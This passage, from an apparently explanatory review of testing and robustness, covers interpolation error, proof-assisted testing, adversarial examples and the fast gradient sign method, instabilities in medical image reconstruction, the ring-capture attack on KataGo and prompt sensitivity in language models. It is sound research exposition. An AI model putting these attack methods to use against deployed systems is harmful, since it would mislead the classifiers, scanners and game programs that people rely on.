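The polynomial is continuous and smooth, but it is too steep. Its slope reaches about 79 at the ends of the interval, while the slope of f never exceeds 3.25. If the polynomial had been no steeper than f, the Lipschitz bound would have kept its output within 3.25 × 0.2 / 2, or about 0.33, of its value at the nearest point.

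Adding more evenly spaced points makes the problem worse, but moving the points helps a great deal. Chebyshev points are closer together towards the ends. The polynomial through 11 of them, at cos((2k − 1)π/22) for k from 1 to 11, is never wrong by more than 0.11.

| Number of points | Largest error, evenly spaced | Largest error, Chebyshev | Lebesgue constant, evenly spaced | Lebesgue constant, Chebyshev |
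|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.92 | 0.109 | about 30 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 59.8 | 0.015 | about 11,000 | 2.9 |

The Lebesgue constant in the last two columns is the factor by which polynomial interpolation can amplify errors at the points. To see where it comes from, write the polynomial as a sum

p(x) = y₁ℓ₁(x) + y₂ℓ₂(x) + … + yₙℓₙ(x)

where y₁ to yₙ are the values at the n points, and each ℓₖ is the polynomial that equals 1 at point k and 0 at all the others. If every value is wrong by at most ε, then p(x) is wrong by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the ℓₖ(x). The Lebesgue constant is the largest value of that sum anywhere in the interval. With 11 evenly spaced points, measurement errors of 0.01 can grow to about 0.3 between the points, and with 21 they can grow to about 110.

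The constant, Λ, depends only on where the points are, and it also bounds the error when the function is measured exactly. The polynomial's largest error is then at most 1 + Λ times that of the best polynomial of the same degree. So if Λ is small and some polynomial of that degree fits the function well, the interpolating polynomial will too.

High-degree polynomials are an extreme choice, and few people would use one to summarise test results. Joining Runge's 11 evenly spaced points with straight lines keeps the largest error to about 0.07, which is smaller than the Chebyshev polynomial's. The example matters for testing because the tester doesn't choose what the system does between the tests. The fitted model already determines that, and a perfect score at the tested points is compatible with straight lines, Runge's polynomial or any other curve through those points.

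### Two tests and a proof

A proved property of the system can let two passed tests bound the outputs between them. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013), in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, use monotonicity. A function is monotone if its output never falls as its input rises, or never rises as its input rises. If a monotone function gives 2 at one test and 4 at the next, every output between the two tests lies between 2 and 4. This bound requires no Lipschitz constant and holds even if the function jumps. If the correct function is also monotone and agrees with the program at both tests, its values between them lie in the same range, so the program can't be wrong by more than 2 there.

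A check for monotonicity would have revealed the error in Runge's polynomial. The true function falls steadily from x = 0 to x = 1, and a model that also did so and matched it at x = 0.8 and x = 1 would have to stay between 0.059 and 0.038 across that interval. Beyond the tested range, monotonicity gives a bound on only one side. If the beam never bends less under a heavier load, it will bend at least 4 mm under 40 kg, but there is no upper limit on how far it might bend.

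Testers can also calculate how many tests they need from the accuracy they want. To keep the error to at most a fraction r of the full output range, Bishop and colleagues space the expected outputs evenly and test the inputs that should produce them. This takes 1 + 1/r tests, or 101 for an accuracy of 1%. If the inputs are evenly spaced instead, a function whose steepest slope is twice its average slope needs 201 tests for the same accuracy.

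Several inputs bring back the cost of the grid. If one variable takes k tests, n variables take roughly (nk)^n, because the errors allowed along each variable have to share the same total. At 1% accuracy that comes to about 41,000 tests for two variables and 28 million for three. Knowing more about the function can bring the number down again. Suppose a program applies the same function h to two successive sensor readings and adds the results. Then

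f(x₁, x₂) = ½f(x₁, x₁) + ½f(x₂, x₂)

so the output for any pair of tested readings follows from tests in which both readings are equal, and k tests are enough. Again the saving comes from a proof about the code.

Bishop and colleagues tried the method on an alarm unit being assessed for nuclear power plants. The unit converts signals such as temperature or pressure into a reading and raises an alarm when the reading passes a limit. Its software has about 12,000 lines of code. They broke the processing into a chain of functions and argued that each was monotone, since a chain of increasing functions is itself increasing. Monotonicity compares two runs of a program, but their tools could only express properties of one run, so they had to add a function that called the original twice and compared the results.

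The proof took 15 days and the tests took one. Together they showed that, in the configuration studied, the output was within 1% of the correct value over the entire input range. The researchers proved some of the functions monotone with automatic tools and others by hand, including much of an input-handling function more than 1,000 lines long, so the result depends partly on human reasoning. They estimated that doing the whole analysis by hand would have taken two days and given less confidence. The proof and tests took much less work than proving the whole program correct, and the case study is a good counterexample to the claim that tests of software never support interpolation.

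### Where neural networks fit

A typical neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. All these steps are continuous, so the network is too, and in this respect it resembles the beam more than the lookup table.

The network's Lipschitz constant is finite but may be very large. If each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, ten layers can stretch it by at most 3^10, or 59,049. The real constant may be far lower, because the directions that one layer stretches most may not be the ones that the next layer stretches most. But a tester who has only the product of the ten factors would need about 295,000 tests to guarantee that every untested output is within 0.1 of a tested one, even for a single input between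 0 and 1. High sensitivity also occurs in practice, since researchers have found networks whose answers change after tiny changes to an image.

Networks with ReLU units also resemble the hybrid systems that Parnas describes, such as a circuit with a few diodes. He expects engineers to verify these by listing the states of the switching parts and applying continuous mathematics within each state. A ReLU unit is either off or passing its input through, and as long as no unit switches, the network's output is a straight-line function of its input. Two tests in the same state would then determine the output at every point on the line between them. But 1,000 units have up to 2^1000 combinations of on and off, and even though many of these can never occur, too many remain to check one by one.

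A network's choice of label can change abruptly even though the scores behind it are continuous. An object detector may give "bicycle" a score of 0.51 and "pedestrian" 0.49, and a slight change in the image can reverse them. If each score has a Lipschitz constant L, the top score's lead over any other can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance between inputs. A tester who knows L can therefore conclude that a label with a lead of m won't change within a distance of m/(2L). That distance is tiny if L is in the tens of thousands.

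Developers can build monotonicity into a network instead of proving it afterwards. If all the weights are zero or positive and the units never respond less to a larger input, every layer is increasing and so is the whole network, by the same reasoning that Bishop and colleagues applied to the alarm unit. This suits predictions that should rise with load or wind speed, but it restricts what the network can learn. It also needs inputs with a meaningful order, so it doesn't suit recognizing cats in photographs, where a brighter pixel doesn't make a cat more likely.

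Language models are harder to place in this scheme because their input is text. A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of two distances, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two pieces of text. "Land if the wind is below 10 m/s" and "Land if the wind is above 10 m/s" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. "Touch down unless it's blowing at 10 metres a second or more" shares few words with the first instruction but means the same. Counting changed characters would put the two opposite instructions closer together than the two equivalent ones. Comparing texts by meaning would do better here, but someone has to decide which differences in meaning count.

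A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and the calculations that follow are mostly continuous in those numbers. Users can't enter a point halfway between "below" and "above", however. "The cases between two tests" has a clear meaning when the tests are wind speeds of 5 and 10 m/s, but when they are two prompts, someone has to define it first.

### A gap inside the training range

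Even without a usable bound, researchers can measure how well a network does in a gap. In *Convolutional neural networks for atomistic systems*, Ryczko, Mills and colleagues (2017) did this by training networks on a very simple task, reporting the distance between two atoms drawn as blurred dots in an image of 256 × 256 pixels. The distances ran from 1 to 3 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For one network, they left out every training image with a distance between 1.67 and 2.33 ångströms, then tested it on distances in that range.

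On new images with distances like those in its training data, the network's mean error was 0.0035 ångströms. In the withheld band it was 0.034, nearly ten times as large. Ryczko and colleagues give the increase as 1,070%, although the errors they report imply about 870%. They describe the network's ability to interpolate as poor.

That judgement depends on what the error is compared with. Predicting the nearest distance seen in training would have given an average error of about 0.165 ångströms across the withheld band, so the network had learned something that also applied there. Its error in the band was also much smaller than the errors outside the training range. Networks trained on only part of the range predicted values at the edge of that part when the true distance lay beyond it. A network that predicts 2 ångströms for every distance between 2 and 3 is wrong by half an ångström on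 average, about 15 times the error in the withheld band.

The gap was also less of an interpolation than it looks. A distance of 2 ångströms lies between 1.5 and 2.5, but the network's input was 65,536 pixel values, not a distance. Averaging an image of atoms 1.5 ångströms apart with one of atoms 2.5 ångströms apart generally gives four faint dots, not two dots 2 ångströms apart. The withheld images were therefore within the range of distances the researchers had in mind, but they weren't mixtures of the training images.

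This is one small experiment, and its gap was in the training data as well as in any tests drawn from the same source. The drone's gap at 7 m/s was only in the tests, because the developers had trained the controller on winds of that speed. Ryczko and colleagues also trained a network on the full range from 1 to 3 ångströms, and its mean error was 0.0016. Someone who tested both networks only at 1.5 and 2.5 ångströms would probably find errors of a few thousandths of an ångström in each, and little sign that one was ten times worse in the middle. They would have to test at 2 ångströms or find out what the training data contained.

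## How unstable are neural networks near inputs they handle correctly?

A neural network's Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest change in its output, so the output of a network with a very large constant might still change gradually almost everywhere. To see how networks behave in practice, researchers have slightly altered inputs that a network handles correctly and compared the outputs. They were looking for instability, a large change in output caused by a change in input that should matter little or not at all.

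### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for such changes to the inputs of image classifiers. Given a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, such as "ostrich", their method looks for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it by repeatedly adjusting r to reduce a penalty, which is higher for larger changes and for lower scores on the wrong label.

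They called the altered images adversarial examples. For every image they tried, on every network, they found one that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They altered pictures of different things so that AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, classified them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps between a pixel's darkest and brightest values.

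Random changes of the same size cause far fewer errors. One of their networks for reading MNIST digits fitted its training images exactly and got only 1.64% of the test images wrong. The search found changes, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, that made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5%. A tester who used random noise would have judged this network stable even against changes larger than those found by the search.

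Adversarial examples made for one network sometimes fool another. Images that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool a somewhat larger digit network also fooled this one 20% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single patterns, almost invisible to people, that change a network's label for most natural images. The same pattern often works on several networks.

### How tiny changes add up

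Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose part of a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and η the list of changes, the new sum is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, the sum rises by

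ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives a model 150,528 inputs. If the mean weight size is 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the weighted sum of the inputs, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, which converts such a sum into a probability, that could raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%.

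Random noise is much weaker because the sign of each change is random, so most of the changes cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. They computed how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one calculation instead of a long search. On MNIST, changes of ε = 0.25 are visible but leave the digits readable. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

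*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off, so the paper traced where the switches occur. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces, and there were more switches in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the result only rules out a network that is linear over the whole distance. Small effects can still add up if the slopes of successive pieces mostly point the same way. The arithmetic is a good explanation of why inputs with many values are vulnerable, though it only roughly describes a deep network.

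### Shifting a photograph by one pixel

Networks can also be unstable when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed six trained networks 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and made one-pixel changes that people can't notice. In one test they cropped a photograph and moved the crop one pixel diagonally. In others they shrank the photograph, placed it on a larger background and either moved it one pixel or made it one pixel bigger. They didn't search for changes that would cause errors.

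The network's top answer changed in up to about 30% of cases, depending on the network and the procedure. For two versions of ResNet50, moving a crop changed the answer 6% and 14% of the time, and moving a shrunken image on a black background changed it 20% and 29% of the time.

This is surprising because the networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. If an object moves, the pattern of responses should move with it. But to save computation, most of these networks keep the responses at only some positions. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its view, and the network keeps every second position. The network then keeps the response only if the eye is on an even-numbered pixel. Deep networks skip positions repeatedly. In one of those tested, the layers together kept one position in 60 along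 each side of the image, so the responses are expected to match exactly for only one shift in 3,600.

The developers had also trained the networks on randomly cropped images, which should have taught them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that the networks had learned this mainly for images similar to the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show a close-up of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical a test image was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the ten most similar training images. The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the answer was close to zero for the most typical images but approached 30% for the least typical, even with random cropping during training. Stability on typical photographs is therefore poor evidence of stability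 on unusual ones.

Blurring the internal responses before discarding positions helped, but one-pixel shifts still changed the answer for about 15% of the shrunken images. Training on a wider variety of shifts helped mainly with shifts like those in the training data. Azulay and Weiss also built a small network that kept every position, whose structure guaranteed that shifting an object would not change the answer. It was about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, similar to a comparable network that skipped positions, but the method takes too much computation for large images.

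### Three instabilities in medical imaging

A classifier has to switch from one label to another somewhere, so there will always be some images whose label a small change can alter. Instability can't be excused this way in medical image reconstruction, where software turns a scanner's measurements into a picture. Established reconstruction methods are stable, meaning that a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the picture.

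Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, a study that the journal *PNAS* published in 2020, tested six neural networks for this task. Four reconstruct magnetic resonance images (MRI) and two reconstruct computed tomography (CT) scans. If A represents the scanner's measuring process, an image x produces measurements y = Ax, and a network f reconstructs the image as f(y). The researchers searched for a small change r to the image that makes

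‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

large, where the double bars measure the size of the difference between the two reconstructions. They also added small details, including card suits and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to check whether these survived reconstruction. Finally, they varied the number of measurements. In the first two tests they ran an established method on the same images, to check that any instability came from the network and not from the task itself.

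| Network | Tiny change found by search | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | severe distortion | preserved | not possible with this network |
| Deep MRI | severe distortion | preserved | better image |
| MRI-VN | severe distortion | partly blurred | no improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | moderate instability, clear false features | – | worse image |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | heavily blurred | worse image |
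| Ell 50 (CT) | – | lost | worse image |

For Deep MRI, a change too small to see produced false features that a doctor could easily mistake for real anatomy. With AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol in a brain scan gradually disappeared as the researchers increased the disturbance, and the result looked like an ordinary noisy scan. Ell 50, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost every added detail. But Deep MRI reproduced the symbols well even though its training images contained none.

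Only the tiny changes required a search. A real scan may well contain a small unfamiliar detail such as a tumour, and a technician may take more measurements to get a clearer picture. Doing well on one stability test is also little evidence of doing well on another, since Deep MRI was among the least stable networks in the first test and the most stable in the other two. Antun and colleagues note that six networks are too few for a general conclusion about network designs, and that harmful artefacts may be rare in practice. They say that finding out would take extensive statistical testing for each network and each pattern of measurements.

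### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

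Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

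The attacking program is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

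The attack uses only legal moves on an ordinary board, so it doesn't artificially alter KataGo's input. KataGo is probably vulnerable because it met too few such rings in training. When a program plays only against itself, both sides share the same habits and the same mistaken view of which stones are safe, so neither is likely to try the attack. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

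KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

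| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training games with rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, that attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, while the attacker that won 42% had used 26%. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring, by getting it to give away two stones. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their results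 also show that a defence can pass a test against every known attack and still fail against a new one.

### Why a smooth exact fit needs a large model

These experiments raise the question of whether instability is an accident of how people train networks or something harder to avoid. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. Take n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p parameters that fits them exactly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the model's Lipschitz constant L is then at least

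σ × √(nd / p)

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels. Roughly n parameters are enough for an exact fit, but with p = n the bound is σ√d, and for images with 150,528 values √d is about 388. To bring the bound down to a level that doesn't grow with the size of the images, the model needs about nd parameters.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels of +1 and −1 assigned at random. It first bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits the labels. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with a limited slope gives nearly the same value for most inputs. Such a function can't often equal both +1 and −1, so at least one of those values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Since both labels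 occur many times among the n examples, the function fits them all with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).

A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This probability is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

The theorem also requires that the parameters not be astronomically large and that small changes to them have limited effects on the model. It requires noise in the data as well, because without it a small, smooth model might fit perfectly. The result gives only a minimum model size. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth exact fit, by storing every example and placing a smooth bump around it. Ordinary training might not find such a fit, even in a larger model.

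Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs and allowed any data in a bounded region. Their bound for neural networks, √(n/p), is weaker because it lacks the factor d. They also proved a bound for models of any size, which grows as n^(1/d). If there is one input variable and 1,000 examples with noisy labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, neighbours are about 0.001 apart, and an exact fit has to jump between their different labels over that distance, however many parameters the model has. With many variables the examples are much farther apart, so this limit matters only when n is extremely large. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later extensions of these laws, including to the error measures that developers commonly use for classifiers.

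Noisy labels also show how an exact fit can harm stability while leaving the average error low. Suppose someone mislabels a training photograph of a pedestrian as "bicycle". A network that fits the training data exactly must output "bicycle" for that photograph, even if it outputs "pedestrian" for very similar ones. If its score for "bicycle" is 1 on the mislabelled photograph and 0 on another photograph at distance δ, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 1/δ. The region of wrong answers around the mislabelled photograph may be so small that hardly any test image falls in it, which is compatible with Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's finding that models can fit wrong labels perfectly and still do well on test data. However, an attacker could aim for that region. Developers can avoid the problem by stopping training before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in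 which early stopping improved robustness.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can find it. Their proof assumes that the algorithm can get approximations of its data to any chosen precision, but never the exact data.

An example far simpler than their theorem shows how this can happen. An algorithm has to choose two nonnegative numbers x and y that add up to 1 and make x + ay as small as possible. If a is slightly above 1, the answer is x = 1 and y = 0, and if a is slightly below 1, it is x = 0 and y = 1. Suppose every approximation of a that the algorithm has read is consistent with a = 1. It has to stop reading and answer at some point, but a could still be slightly above or below 1, and any choice of x will be wrong by at least a half in one of those cases.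 Therefore no algorithm can always find a correct answer, even though one exists for every a.

Such barriers apply to particular families of problems. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes related work in which the same three researchers identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network for reconstructing images. One such condition is sparsity in levels, which roughly means a few numbers are enough to describe the image at each scale of detail.

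*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) considers training procedures for ReLU networks whose architecture (the number and size of the layers) is fixed in advance. It proves that for many simple classification problems, every such procedure gives a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. The theorem doesn't apply when developers adapt the architecture to the problem. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can find the weights that minimise the training error of a certain small network, but an algorithm might still find other weights that give nearly the same function. These theorems are good reasons not to assume that better training will always remove instability, but they don't show how common instability is in networks that people use.

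### How much this matters in ordinary use

Many of the worst inputs may almost never occur by chance. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. In the linear example above, where every weight had size 0.01, the attacker shifted the sum by 5.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random one-step changes shift it even a twentieth as far in the harmful direction is below 10^−81, so random camera noise would almost never produce such a pattern.

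This argument is strong for systems that face only random disturbances, but it doesn't cover one-pixel shifts, which changed up to 30% of answers without any search for errors. It also fails when a person or program is looking for errors. The food-aid optimiser described earlier was only looking for cheap baskets, but it found the ones its model got wrong. In Go, one person could learn an attack from a computer's games and use it repeatedly.

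Developers can reduce instability with adversarial training, which teaches the network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this cut the error rate on images altered by their fast method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on ordinary test images slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the network was still very confident when it was wrong, and the 17.9% applies only to one fast attack, so a more thorough search might find more errors.

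This protection requires developers to keep generating new attacks as the network changes. In the nine-round Go defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Stability can also reduce accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST with penalties that kept the weights small. The strongest penalty raised the distortion needed to make a classifier fail on every training image from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the ordinary test error from 7.4% to 20%.

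Larger networks seem to be more stable. Bubeck and Sellke discuss earlier experiments in which other researchers adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack, jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. If the digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, rather than one for each of their 784 pixels, Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness predicts that a smooth fit needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters, which is fairly close to the experimental results. Similar reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion for ImageNet, more than the 100 million to 1 billion in robustly trained networks at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

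Go is a less encouraging case. KataGo beat earlier superhuman programs after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days, but with 4,096 search visits per move it still lost nearly every game to a program that amateurs can beat.

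## How much do language models vary across versions of the same task?

Researchers test a language model's stability by comparing its performance on versions of a task that a competent person would solve in the same way. They can't change a prompt by a fixed amount, as they do with the pixels of an image, because there is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. The versions usually aren't adversarial examples, because nobody has searched for wordings that cause errors.

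| Kind of version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Question: A depot has 14 drones and lends out 5. How many are left? |
| Changed formatting | QUESTION – A depot has 14 drones and lends out 5. How many are left? |
| Paraphrase | If a depot with 14 drones lends out 5 of them, how many does it still have? |
| New names and numbers | Question: A school has 17 laptops and lends out 6. How many are left? |
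| Reordered premises | Question: A depot lends out 5 drones. It had 14 to begin with. How many are left? |
| Repeated run | The original text again, unchanged |

New numbers change the correct answer but not the method for finding it. In all the other versions, the answer is still 9.

### How an equivalent version can change the answer

A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Changing the formatting changes the tokens, so it shifts the scores even if the meaning stays the same. A paraphrase does the same, and it may be less similar to the training data than the original. If the question comes from a published test, the training data may include its exact wording and the answer. New numbers can make the arithmetic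 harder, because a model may split a long number into several tokens, and its training data probably contains fewer examples of that number. The order of the premises matters because most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for one sentence can't depend on later sentences.

Repeating a run can change the answer because the software often picks tokens at random. If token i has score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

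exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same text twice. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention such rounding among the reasons that outputs vary at temperature zero, along with the number of requests a server processes together and how its processors schedule their work. The differences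 are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, and the model then continues from different text.

### Prompt formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt formatting affects accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed only in details such as capitalization, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. For each task, they drew 10 formats at random and calculated the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

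The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. A search of 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove this variation.

Some of the typical spread could be due to chance. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 70%, and each had its own 1,000 questions, the best and worst would differ by about 4.5 points on average. Using the same questions for every format, as Sclar and colleagues did, should make this difference smaller. Chance can't explain the spreads of 15 points or more that a fifth of the tasks showed in all the LLaMA-2 experiments.

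The choice of format could also change which model did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A developer who compared the two models in a single format could therefore have chosen the wrong one based on a statistically significant result.

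### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the content of the questions instead. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. Every version of a problem required the same reasoning steps. They tested 25 models, nearly all with greedy decoding.

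The standard deviations reported across the 50 sets also give a rough estimate of how often a model's success depends on the version. Suppose a model solves problem i in a fraction pᵢ of its versions. The model then gets different results on two randomly chosen versions with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of the score on a set of 100 problems is the sum of the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by 100², so the average probability of different results is 200 times that variance. The last column below gives this estimate.

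| Model | Score on the original 100 problems | Mean score on new versions | Standard deviation across sets | Estimated chance that two versions have different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 18% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 23% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 points | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 7% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 7% |

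Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, a gap that Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise but that isn't surprising for sets of only 100 questions. If a model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is more than Gemma's 3.0. But the variation means that the model solved some problems in one version and failed them in another. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

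Their more controversial finding is that most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. They suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesise that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence for a general drop is weaker than it first appears, because the statistical test Mirzadeh and colleagues used treats the original score as exact, when a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they don't accept that their paper's main point depends on such tests.

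Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by template. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this accounted for half of those changes. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect in any of four other prompt formats. But with only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may have had small drops too.

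### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger differences on a single easy problem. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers used four sets of numbers and ran each version 60 times.

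GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, and almost always right when she had 4 brothers and 1 sister. The pattern was similar with three different sets of instructions. The models did well on control questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer and requires the same addition. Their errors therefore did not come from arithmetic or from failing to recognize that Alice is a girl.

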